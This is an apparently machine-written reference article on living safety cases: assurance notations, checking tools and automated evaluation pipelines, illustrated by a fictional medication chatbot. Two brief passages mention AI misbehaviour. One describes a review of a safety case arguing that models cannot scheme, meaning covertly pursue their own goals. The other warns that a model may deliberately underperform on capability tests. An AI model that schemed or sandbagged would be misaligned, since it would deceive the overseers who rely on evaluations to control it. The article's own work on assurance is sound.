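# Continuous assurance pipelines and tools for living safety cases

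## Safety cases, and why they fall out of date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people or wreck property, such as nuclear reactors and railway signals. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the car industry and healthcare have since adopted it. In the UK, a new defence, nuclear or rail system needs a safety case before it can be approved (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*, 2020). More recently, AI developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The general form, whose claim may concern security, reliability or some other property, is called an assurance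 case.

A safety case can only be true of a particular system at a particular time. If the system changes and the document does not, the argument describes a system that is no longer running. A living safety case is meant to prevent this by using software to maintain the links between the argument and its evidence, so that a change to the system shows up in the argument. An assurance pipeline is the set of automated steps that produce evidence, check it, attach it to claims and report which claims still hold.

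### Reading a small safety case

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from Adelard, the consultancy that devised the CAE notation, defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a reference to something like a hardware reliability report. The argument describes the approach that connects the two, such as considering the safety of each subsystem in turn.

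Adelard treats the argument as optional where the step from evidence to claim is obvious to the intended readers, but in AI that step often isn't obvious. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework in which a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader can't tell from such a diagram why passing those tests should rule out an attack nobody has thought of yet.

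The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. It represents the same elements with different names and shapes. A claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle, the reasoning is a "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle. An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head points to an assumption or to context, such as the operating conditions in which the claim applies. Loops are not allowed, because a claim must not end up supporting itself. By placing two goals under a parent, the author asserts that the parent is true if both of them are. Drawing an argument this way makes it easier to see where to disagree, but the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which publishes the GSN standard, warns that it does not establish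 that the argument is true.

The example below recurs throughout this reference. It concerns a fictional medication-information assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from the public about medicines.

```
C0  The assistant rarely gives a dangerous dosing answer
 |
 +-- C1  The model's dangerous-answer rate is below 0.5%
 |        +-- E1  600 test answers, none dangerous
 |
 +-- C2  The output filter catches at least 90% of dangerous answers
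 |        +-- E2  A filter test
 |
 +-- C3  Real questions resemble those tested
          +-- E3  An audited sample of production questions
```

C0 depends on C1, C2 and C3. The model is the language model that writes the answers, and the output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those it judges dangerous. If fewer than one in 200 of the model's answers is dangerous and the filter blocks nine in ten of those, fewer than one answer in 2,000 should be dangerous and still reach the user. The 600 answers in E1 are about the fewest that can support a limit of 0.5% at 95% confidence, even if none of them is dangerous. C3 has no number, but the numbers in C1 and C2 are of little use without it. If the test questions all concern adults but half of the real ones come from parents of small children, C1 may be correct for the test questions and still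 provide almost no information about the people using the product.

### Tests that run whenever something changes

Most of the tools for keeping such a case current come from ordinary software development, where teams practise continuous integration (CI). Programmers keep their code in a shared store, and each time someone submits a change, a server rebuilds the program and runs a set of tests, usually within minutes. One test might give a dose calculator a weight of 20 kilograms and a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram, and check that the result is 200 milligrams. Otherwise the test fails, and the team normally keeps the change out until somebody fixes it.

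An AI evaluation is also a repeatable test, but of how a model or system behaves. Evaluating the medication assistant means asking it a fixed list of questions, recording the answers and grading each one as dangerous or not. The grader may be a pharmacist, a program or another language model. The dose calculator's test gave a pass or fail, but this evaluation gives a rate of dangerous answers, so somebody has to decide in advance what rate is acceptable. The rate can vary slightly between runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

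*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many AI systems have no stable right answer to test against, so evaluators compare them with a baseline or rely on expert consensus. Graders can look up a maximum daily dose in a reference book, but two pharmacists may disagree about whether an answer to a vague question was too reassuring, and E1 depends on how they resolved that disagreement.

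### Why a document written once goes stale

Safety engineers knew about this problem long before language models. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on the literature and on conversations with Rolls-Royce engineers. They begin by noting that a safety case can prove wrong even if nothing changes, because someone normally writes it before the system first operates. It therefore rests on predictions, and experience will contradict some of them. Regulations also change, often after an accident, and so do designs and the way operators behave. Kelly and McDermid's example of a change in operators is the response to the warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers notice the buzzer and act, but if it sounds too often, they learn to cancel it by reflex. That assumption is then false, even though the buzzer still works and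 would pass any test of the buzzer itself.

Finding everything that a change affects is laborious, because claims, assumptions and evidence depend on one another. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, notes that a seemingly minor change can have a major effect and force engineers to repeat verification work. Lee and colleagues, however, describe the safety justification for a conventional system as largely settled from validation until the next design change or certification cycle.

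An AI product gets few such quiet periods, and the medication assistant shows why.

The model may change without any action by the assistant's operator, who probably rents it from another company. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general-purpose name currently stood for. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in continuous service from May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions. None of the companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one in the published safety evaluation. The study used only public documents and ordinary responses from the services, so it measures what outsiders can check, not how often the models change. For an operator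 that relies on the public documents, E1 may therefore describe a model that is no longer in service.

The prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, changes too. If an editor adds a request for shorter answers, the assistant may drop the sentence about the maximum daily dose. Tools can also change. If the assistant looks up doses in an outside database, and the database switches a field from milligrams per dose to milligrams per day, the assistant becomes dangerous even though nobody has changed the assistant itself. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) catalogues failures of this sort, including out-of-date search indexes and expired permissions. It describes a legal department in a large aerospace company that was using a home-made AI agent for sensitive tasks. When someone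 asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody there could answer.

What users ask can also change, which weakens C3. In a bad flu season, for example, more parents ask about children's doses. The tests become outdated too. Medical guidance can change and make the answer key wrong, or the test questions can leak into the training data of a later model, which then does well because it has already seen them. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 paper on validating AI agents, uses the term "evidence decay" for this general problem. It also observes that a claim made at release can go stale without the system ever failing a release test, which is a problem for anyone relying on CI.

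The people maintaining the case may also be working with evidence that an AI tool selected or summarised, and changes may come too fast for them to keep the case up to date by hand. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives both as reasons why the traditional assurance case, which assumes a fairly stable system and body of evidence, fits AI badly.

### Dynamic safety cases

Kelly and McDermid wanted the safety case to be a "living argument". British railway regulations of 1994 required operators to revise their safety cases whenever appropriate, but the rules and standards of the time offered little advice on how to do so, and practice lagged. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Ewen Denney, who works on safety cases at NASA's Ames Research Center, acknowledged a common perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it", but thought the criticism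 unfair.

The phrase "dynamic safety case" goes back to a four-page paper by Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. It proposed a way to put through-life assurance into practice, gave a set of principles, a lifecycle and an aviation example, and listed what a formal version would still need. A later talk by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, supplied much of the mechanism. "Updating the safety case" can mean three different things.

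Updating the evidence means replacing a result, or feeding it live data, without rewording the claims. In the 2023 design, a piece of evidence can depend on a monitored signal, and the software colours each node of the diagram green, orange or red according to how much confidence it deserves. Colours pass from children to parents, and a parent turns green only if all its children are green. The rule for red can be strict, so that one red child turns the parent red, or permissive, so that a green sibling prevents this. C0 needs all three of its supporting claims, so only the strict rule makes sense for it.

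Updating the argument means changing the claims or the reasoning. Suppose the medication assistant can now read photographs of medicine labels. The case contains no claim about misread labels, so somebody has to write one. Repeating E1 with the same typed questions won't help. Revising the argument is a more significant change than adding a new test result. In the static tradition, as Denney, Menzies and Pai describe it, having to revise an argument after the system enters service implies that the argument was invalid to begin with.

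Updating the decision means reconsidering whether the system may keep operating, and on what terms. Denney, Menzies and Pai give a rule for the underlying calculation. If an unwanted event occurred *m* times in *N* missions, its estimated probability is *p* = *m*/*N*, and the next *k* missions have an allowance of *t* = *kp* further events. For example, if 2 of 1,000 landings were short, the next 500 have an allowance of one short landing. If one or none occurs, the estimate stands. If four occur, the new estimate is 6 in 1,500, twice the old one, and the analyst recalculates the probability of an accident. If the accident risk remains below the agreed target, the operator can strengthen a safeguard or accept the increase. If the risk is above the target, the design is probably unsafe, and the operator may have to stop.

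Software can do much of the evidence updating, but the deployment decision is a separate step. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, keeps separate records of the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision so that none is treated as a substitute for another. A passing test does not by itself change the status of a claim, nor does a well-supported claim by itself authorise deployment.

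AI safety cases have been slow to reflect all this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how developers should update a case after deployment among the topics that still needed research. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that certain models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing their own goals. The reviewers report that the case did not define the deployed system it was about. They think an operational case should at least state which events trigger a reassessment and under what conditions the case ceases to hold.

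### The pipeline as a loop

With those pieces in place, an assurance pipeline amounts to one loop. Here it is for the medication assistant.

1. A change arrives. The company that supplies the language model issues a new version.
2. Tests run. The pipeline puts the 600 questions to the new version, and none of the answers is dangerous.
3. Results attach to claims. The new result takes the place of the old E1 under C1, together with a record of which version produced it.
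4. Affected claims reopen. C1 has fresh support. But the filter test behind C2 used dangerous answers that the old model wrote, and the new model may phrase its mistakes differently, so C2 reopens although nobody altered the filter. C0 needs C2, and it reopens as well.
5. A person decides. The operator's safety lead might keep the old version in service until someone repeats the filter test, or release the new one to a small group under supervision.

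Every test in this example passed, but the change still reopened the top claim. Kelly and McDermid split the response to a change into a damage phase, in which engineers trace what the change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. A repair can also do damage. If the safety lead responds by adding a warning to the prompt, that is another change, and engineers have to go through both phases again. They don't have to repeat every test each time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and reserves a renewed evaluation for changes to things like the robot's body or its physical authority.

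Parts of the loop exist in working software. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) present a tool that regenerates GSN arguments when the results of one of their two mathematical checking methods change. People still link the other method's results by hand. The design also marks a claim "Reopened" when monitoring shows that an assumption has failed, and it leaves high-stakes repairs to manual review. So far the team has carried out only the design-time stage, on the illustrative case of a nuclear inspection robot.

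Rechecking evidence seems to take little computing time. In the prototype described in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026), software running on a single machine rechecked whether existing evidence satisfied a changed policy in about a millisecond, without rerunning the security tool that had produced the evidence. Whether the software admits the right evidence is left for later study. Under Srivastava's rules for the last step of the loop, when evidence behind an authorisation lapses, the register reports that someone must make a decision but does not make it. Srivastava also states that nobody has yet tested empirically whether the framework leads to better decisions.

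Feakins and colleagues raise an objection that automation does not address. They argue that AI safety cases mostly try to show that a finished system did nothing bad under test, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because its test flights succeeded. The same objection applies to the medication assistant's case. E1, E2 and E3 can all be up to date, but none of them records what the model learned from or why anyone thought a chatbot should answer dosing questions.

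## Writing a safety case as data that software can check

In the loop above, C2 reopened because the model had changed. To reopen it, software has to find C2 and follow its links, which it can't do from a picture of the case. A drawing program stores C0 as a rectangle containing text and the link from C0 to C1 as a line, so it would not detect that someone had attached E2 to the wrong claim.

### From a drawing to a model

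A model of the case stores its structure as data, while a drawing only shows it. Each node has a type, such as claim or evidence, and an identifier that stays the same when someone rewords the text. Links also have types, so software can distinguish "this evidence supports that claim" from "this claim applies only in that context". An evidence node also holds a reference to the evidence itself, such as the file of 600 graded answers, instead of just a title like "dosing test report".

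Once nodes have types, software can enforce rules about them. Denney and Pai (2017), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, set out the rules in AdvoCATE, the toolset they developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Formally, an argument consists of a set of nodes, a set of labels giving each node its type, description, metadata and status, and a relation that connects the nodes. The connections must form trees, which rules out loops. Five further conditions apply:

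- Every tree starts from a goal.
- Links lead out of goals and strategies only.
- A goal cannot link directly to another goal.
- A strategy cannot link directly to another strategy or to evidence.
- Only goals and strategies can carry the mark "to be developed".

The medication assistant's case breaks the third condition because C0 leads straight to C1, C2 and C3, with no strategy in between to explain why those three claims are enough. Denney and Pai acknowledge that practitioners often skip this step, and AdvoCATE also accepts a looser version of the rules.

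Users can also write their own checks, such as one that requires every goal to lead eventually to evidence. When Denney and Pai ran this check on part of the safety case for an unmanned aircraft called the Swift, it failed and listed the goals that had no evidence under them. Structural rules don't constrain the text inside a node, so if C1 read "The pharmacy closes at six" and E1 stayed below it, every structural rule would still pass. A check's name can also be misleading. One sample metric in the paper is called "developedClaimRatio", but its formula divides the number of *undeveloped* goals by the number of all goals, so it rises as the case becomes less complete.

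### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is an international standard from the Object Management Group, a software modelling standards consortium. A metamodel specifies what a model may contain. According to *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), GSN and CAE were not enough because neither notation can point to a particular cell of a spreadsheet or part of a design model. This is because engineers first used both in paper documents, which refer to other documents by name.

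SACM divides a case into packages. Argument packages hold the claims and the links between them, artefact packages record where outside files are and what format they have, and terminology packages define the words. An element can also carry a constraint, a small rule that software can run. Here is part of the medication assistant's case in this form, with much of the detail of a real SACM file left out:

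```
argument package: MedicationAssistant
  claim C0   "The assistant rarely gives a dangerous dosing answer"
  claim C1   "The model's dangerous-answer rate is below 0.5%"
  claim C2   "The output filter catches at least 90% of dangerous answers"
  claim C3   "Real questions resemble those tested"    [needs support]
  link L1    from C1, C2, C3  to C0
  link L2    from E1          to C1

artefact package: TestResults
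  artefact E1
    location     results/dosing-test.json
    format       JSON
    constraint   answers >= 600 and dangerous = 0

terminology package: Terms
  "dangerous answer"   an answer that could lead to a harmful dose
```

C3 is marked "needs support" because this is the safety case before launch, when there are no production questions to audit. If a pharmacist regraded one of the 600 answers as dangerous, the constraint on E1 would fail, and software could follow L2 to C1 and L1 to C0. But if an editor tightened the limit in C1 to 0.1%, nothing would fail, even though that limit needs about 3,000 answers with none dangerous. The limit appears in C1 only as text, and nothing in the file ties it to the rule.

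A shared format should also let a case move between tools. An early paper by Denney, Pai and Pohl, *AdvoCATE*, lists conversion to and from the formats of other widely used tools as a feature. Adoption of SACM has been slower. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no tool yet used everything SACM offers, and their own tool still drew its arguments in GSN.

### Working tools and their users

AdvoCATE is among the most ambitious of the tools. Its developers and their colleagues have used it on real unmanned-aircraft projects, where one slice of a safety case contained more than 500 elements. According to NASA, by 2020 the US aviation and nuclear regulators had received briefings on it, and companies making self-driving cars and medical devices were among those that had requested it, though a request doesn't show that a company used it. In the version the 2017 paper describes, a query could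 search only one argument at a time and could not look inside linked files, and each connection to an outside verification tool needed its own code. A safety case has to convince its evaluators, and Denney told NASA that the developers had written safety cases but had no personal experience of evaluating them.

ASCE is a commercial product from Adelard. Denney and Pai, who work on a rival tool, called it mature and possibly among the most widely used. On its sales page, Adelard quotes unnamed satisfied customers from the Ministry of Defence, an aerospace firm and a high-risk industrial site, and mentions no limitations. To help keep a case from going stale, an author can embed a paragraph or table from a source document in it. When the source changes, ASCE lists the differences and the author chooses which updates to accept.

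ExplicitCase comes from fortiss, a research institute in Munich. According to its help page, *Assurance Case Maintenance*, a safety engineer marks an argument element as challenged, which turns it red, and then requests the potential impact, which turns other elements yellow. Yellow means only that the change might matter, and the engineer has to decide whether it does. No users are named on the page.

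| Tool | What it stores | What it checks | What it automates | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvoCATE | Hazards, requirements, arguments, evidence | Structural rules and properties that users write | Filling in standard argument patterns, producing views and reports | Denney and Pai |
| ASCE | CAE, GSN and risk diagrams, narrative, linked evidence | Structure against the rules of the notation | Refreshing embedded text, summarising changes, reports | Adelard |
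| ExplicitCase | GSN arguments with links to system models | Consistency between argument and system model | Highlighting elements that a change might affect | fortiss |
| ACME | SACM and GSN arguments with links to models, spreadsheets and proofs | Rules that users write, and formal proofs | Running all these checks from the argument | Wei and colleagues |

Large manufacturers have begun to try such tools in production. Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* describes ArcCert, which Lockheed Martin uses in pilot projects to build assurance cases in parallel with its software pipelines. The tool collects most of the evidence automatically. According to the company, users report that preparing for certification takes less time, but the talk abstract gives no figures.

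### ACCESS: an argument linked to engineering models

ACCESS is a method for developing a system around its assurance case, and ACME is the tool that supports it. The method has seven steps. In the first three, engineers plan, create and refine the case alongside the design. They check the engineering models in the fourth step and the whole case in the fifth. The last two steps connect the case to data from the system in operation. Wei and colleagues demonstrate the method on an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. A component called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot and is supposed to keep the vehicle from hitting things or splashing the workers.

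The simplest link is to a spreadsheet of hardware failures. A rule attached to the evidence opens the spreadsheet and calculates

metric = 1 − (rate of uncovered faults) / (total failure rate of safety-related parts),

where an uncovered fault is one that can violate a safety goal and that no safety mechanism catches. The target is 0.9. In the published fragment, the safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 129 per billion hours, of which 8.5 is uncovered, so the metric is 0.934 and the check passes. A microcontroller contributes 1 to the 8.5, because error correction catches 99% of its 100 failures. If an engineer revised the 99% to 90%, it would contribute 10, the metric would fall to 0.864, and the next evaluation would mark that evidence as failed.

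Another link goes to the design of the Last Response Engine. The argument includes a claim that the engine switches to a cautious mode when a collision threatens. The evidence is a rule that checks the design model for the required transitions between modes, including the speed and distance at which each one applies. If someone deletes a transition, the check fails. But the rule is a program and can itself contain mistakes. According to the paper's text, the rule looks for transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed code looks up t4, t6 and t7. This may be only a mistake in the printed version, but a rule that looked up the wrong transition could pass even if a required one was missing.

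The third link is to Isabelle, a proof assistant. Users write definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. Isabelle checks every step and can find some steps itself. Here the theorem is that the Last Response Engine never deadlocks, which means it never reaches a state from which it cannot proceed. When someone evaluates the case, ACME sends the file to an Isabelle server, reads the reply and marks the evidence with an error if the proof fails. The team deliberately introduced an error to show that this works.

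For the operational steps, ACME checked every 50 milliseconds whether obstacle readings lay within fixed ranges, such as a depth between −10 and 0. The readings came from a simulation because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. The vehicle can read the result and move to a safe state, but ACME never controls the vehicle. A range check catches nonsensical sensor readings but would miss a sensor stuck on a plausible value.

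Wei and colleagues also timed three engineers of similar experience applying the method to two subsystems. One worked by hand, another with modelling tools but without ACME, and the third with ACME. On the first subsystem they took 505, 262 and 87 minutes. The engineer working by hand could not do the two operational steps, so it is fairer to compare only the first five steps, which took 505, 185 and 83 minutes. On the second subsystem the totals were 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. The gaps are large, but each method had only one engineer, so the effect of the tool cannot be separated from the speed of the person. The trial measured time and the number of elements in each case, but not the quality of the arguments. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may not know the language they have to write the rules in, and that ACME detects the effect of a change only when an evaluation runs.

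### Structure, logic and truth

A pass from one of these tools can mean different things. The structural rules in AdvoCATE check that the case is well formed, with every link joining the right kinds of node. Software can check this completely, but a nonsensical argument can still pass.

Software can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises once somebody has turned the claims into formulas. For the medication assistant, let *p* be the rate at which the model gives dangerous answers and *q* the share of those that the filter catches. Dangerous answers then reach users at a rate of *p*(1 − *q*). With the limits in C1 and C2, this gives the earlier figure of fewer than one in 2,000, and Isabelle could confirm that step easily. Turning the claims into formulas is most of the work. Someone has to replace "rarely" in C0 with a number and notice that C3 is too weak. The calculation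 needs *p* to be no higher and *q* no lower on real questions than in testing, and "Real questions resemble those tested" doesn't imply that.

ACME can translate a whole argument into Isabelle, but the resulting check is mostly structural, unlike the deadlock proof, where Isabelle checks the logic. The published algorithm copies each claim across as text and writes each inference as a statement that one claim "is supported by" others. Isabelle can then find missing references and claims that still need support, but it has no formulas from which to derive the top claim.

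Checking the structure and arithmetic does not show that the premises are true. If the graders overlooked an overdose that came from combining two medicines, E1 would be wrong, but the structure and arithmetic would still pass. A second grading program might catch the mistake, but the case would then depend on a new premise about that program's accuracy. Wei and colleagues make the same point about proofs. A proof about a formal model is never enough, because someone also has to show that the model matches the real machine. In their example case, that part of the argument is still undeveloped.

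### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, asks authors to make each step explicit enough for someone to attack. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe how it extends CAE. Every step in the argument has to be one of five types:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim specific, as when "rarely" becomes "fewer than one answer in 2,000".
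- **Substitution** replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as replacing a claim about real questions with one about test questions.
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, perhaps one for adults' doses and one for children's.
- **Calculation** derives a claim from numbers, as in multiplying the model's error rate by the filter's miss rate.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a result such as E1 to the claim it supports.

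Authors can also add side claims, which justify a step. C3 would make more sense as a side claim, because it justifies moving from test questions to real ones and doesn't describe the model or the filter. Defeaters are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. For example, "The graders missed overdoses from combined medicines" is a defeater for E1. Authors must either answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. They aim to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the judgement, which is a demanding standard for a chatbot whose model may change next month.

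This addresses a weakness of the structural checks, since a missing defeater does not show up as a broken link. But the method relies on people to think of the defeaters. Chen and colleagues also report that it has no standard way to break a case down and too little automation for software that changes often. To address these problems, they made spreadsheet templates for each phase of development and tried them on a self-driving system from the British company Wayve. Much of the evidence in the templates consists of audit reports and checks on staff qualifications. Software to turn the templates into Assurance 2.0 diagrams is still future work, though Adelard says ASCE includes a format aligned with the method.

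### The Composable Assurance Framework

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further in automation and proposes that the pipeline itself should combine test results into a verdict on the whole system. The basic unit of this Composable Assurance Framework is a "formal safety assertion" with six fields. For C1 it might look like this:

```
property      Dosing.DangerousAnswerRate
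description   How often the model gives a dangerous dosing answer
metric        Share of 600 test answers that pharmacists graded dangerous
value         0
evidence      Hash of the model, link to the test log
context       Prompt version, question set, model settings
```

A hash is a short code computed from a file. In practice it changes whenever the file does, so it links a test result to the exact file tested. This works when the operator has the model file, but the operator of the medication assistant rents its model and has no file to hash.

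Three kinds of rule then combine the assertions. *Propagation* rules calculate how a change affects a property. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the operator adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule takes the weighted average, 0.92, which is fair for the collection as a whole. But users do not pick documents at random, and if half of their questions concerned the new material, the accuracy of the documents they relied on would be 0.875.

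*Dependency* makes one property conditional on others. Zhao defines a chatbot as "truthful" only if its data is accurate and it retrieves the right documents. A release policy can then refer to "truthful" without repeating the details, and nobody has to rewrite the policy if the definition changes. However, the formula makes the two conditions necessary for truthfulness, while the policy relies on them being sufficient. A chatbot can meet both conditions and still be untruthful, for example by retrieving an accurate leaflet but misstating the dose.

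*Aggregation* combines the same property across several components. Zhao's example is a pair of models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and one possible "conservative" rule is to take the minimum, 0.6. Whether that is conservative depends on how the system uses its parts. Suppose that the medication assistant finds the right leaflet for 80 of 100 questions and copies the right figure for 60, and that a safe answer needs both. It fails on the first task 20 times and on the second 40 times. If the failures never fall on the same question, 60 answers go wrong and only 40 are safe. In general,

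P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1,

which here gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It reaches 0.6 only if every leaflet failure falls on a question where the copying fails too, so the minimum is the best possible outcome, not a safe lower bound. The error also grows with the number of parts. With ten components that each work 99% of the time, the minimum is 0.99 but the guaranteed figure is 0.90, and with a hundred components nothing is guaranteed at all.

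Using the lower score can be safe for a pair of voting models. If the models score 0.6 and 0.8 on the same inputs and the system settles disagreements by tossing a coin, it is right 70% of the time however their errors overlap, so 0.6 is an underestimate. A pipeline that uses the minimum therefore has to record whether the system needs both components to work or only one.

The policy gate compares the combined assertions with fixed thresholds and allows or blocks the release. It still applies in production. In the case study, the policy sends an alert when factual errors exceed 3% of answers and restores the previous version when they exceed 4%. The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which triggers both. Zhao suggests that users have probably started asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. If so, the older version is unlikely to do better, and the rollback follows the policy without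 fixing the problem.

Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept and says the framework suits evidence that is certain and easy to express in numbers. For matters of judgement, Zhao proposes extending the gate to require a signed expert review alongside the automated results. Another proposed extension would let the value field hold a confidence interval. This would help with C1, where 0 out of 600 could otherwise be mistaken for a rate of zero.

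### Scaling up

Lee and colleagues list, but do not measure, several obstacles to maintaining cases in this way for large AI systems. Live data can produce more evidence than anyone can process. Automatically updating an argument's structure when the AI's behaviour changes takes a lot of computation. There are also no common standards or robust infrastructure for managing the evidence and updates.

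Wei and colleagues timed ACME on their largest real collection of models, which had 5,689 elements, and evaluating it took 4.1 seconds. Evaluating copies of the same models, totalling more than five million elements, took 48.3 seconds. A set about a hundred times larger would not load, because ACME has to read each model into memory in full. Computing time was therefore not a problem at the size of their real projects, but the timings cover only running rules that somebody had already written. When the system changes, someone also has to work out which rules still test the right thing, and Chen and colleagues expect a full self-driving case to involve more than 150 subcases.

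## Running safety evaluations automatically on every change

ACME evaluates its rules in seconds because the results they check already exist. Producing a result like E1, which has 600 graded answers, takes longer. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, measured about six seconds per additional test on a marketing chatbot. At that speed, running the 600 questions one after another would take about an hour. An operator might accept that before a release, but not every time an editor corrects a typo in the prompt, so testing in stages makes sense.

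### Three stages of testing

For the medication assistant, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Trigger | Cost | What the pipeline records | Failures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | Someone proposes a change | A few minutes | The result for each question, the version of the change | Broken tools, common errors, old failures that have returned |
| Full suite | The team picks a version to release | An hour to several days | Every answer and grade, exact versions and settings | Rarer errors, side effects that nobody expected from the change |
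| Human-led tests | A new model or feature, or a fixed date | Days or weeks of specialists' time | The method, participants, transcripts and findings | Failures nobody has written a test for, correct answers that people misread |

The quick stage might have 40 questions. If the dose database went offline, most of the answers would be wrong, and the team would know within about four minutes. But if a change made one answer in 100 dangerous, the team would miss it about two times in three with 40 random questions, and about once in 400 with all 600.

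Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, developers had added a prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of testing found no regressions, meaning properties that had become worse since the old version, and the change went out on April 16. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop in the quality of the work, not in safety, for two models. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

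A larger test suite won't catch a failure that depends on something the tests never do. That spring, Claude Code also had a bug that made it discard its earlier reasoning on every turn, but only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Tests that each open a new conversation and ask one question would never trigger such a bug, however many there were.

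### Tests that need people

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how companies test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. Automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, take days. Deeper assessments add manual tests and expert review, and take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need investigation.

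In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model do something harmful. They can follow up on a strange answer in ways no script anticipated, and so find failures that nobody has written a test for. Their discoveries can then become automatic tests. Maiorano's framework similarly turns failures from internal use into new test questions, but each new question only checks for a failure that someone has already found.

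In a human uplift study, novices attempt a task, some with the model and some with only ordinary resources, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. A similar study for the medication assistant could ask parents to measure out a child's dose using either the chatbot or the printed leaflet. If the chatbot correctly writes "2.5 ml" and a parent draws up 25 ml, the child gets ten times the dose. A pharmacist grading the text would pass that answer, and a language model simulating the parent wouldn't show how often real parents make the mistake.

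Researchers also have to recruit enough participants to detect a difference and assign them to groups at random. Faster computers don't help much with this. The Forum considers these studies too resource-intensive to repeat for every model and suggests running them periodically, then carrying the results over to representative models. A safety case that relies on carried-over results must also claim that the current model is no more capable in the relevant respect than the one studied. Less resource-intensive benchmarks can help support that claim. If a new model's scores jump, the old study may no longer apply. The Forum warns that unexpectedly low scores also need a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

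### Inspect and what its logs preserve

Teams can run evaluations with existing software instead of writing their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework in which an evaluation combines a dataset of questions, a "solver" that obtains answers from the model and a scorer that grades them. The institute says it comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* is a collection of evaluations maintained by a London nonprofit, which asks anyone who finds a fault in one to upload logs that demonstrate it. Other frameworks search for new tests instead of running existing ones. STELLAR, which Maiorano describes, varies the content and style of inputs to search for those that make an application fail, but it does not make release decisions.

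Inspect writes a log for each evaluation it runs. Going by the fields listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, a simplified log for E1 might contain:

```
status      success
model       model name and settings
dataset     name, location, IDs of the 600 questions
revision    version of the test code, any uncommitted changes
packages    versions of the software libraries
samples     each question, answer, score and error
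results     600 planned, 600 completed, 600 scored
```

The log keeps the model's answers, so a pharmacist can regrade an answer a year later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* describes a regrading function that preserves the original score, records who changed it and why, and recalculates the totals.

Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes, so a log may contain incomplete results. According to the documentation, users should check the log's status before analysing the numbers. The three counts under "results" can also differ. If an operator ends the run early, the planned number stays at 600, and other software could then treat the run as finished. Newer versions of Inspect guard against this by also counting the questions that the run completed. Grading can be incomplete too. If the scorer grades 450 answers and none is dangerous, the measured rate is zero, but 150 answers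 remain ungraded.

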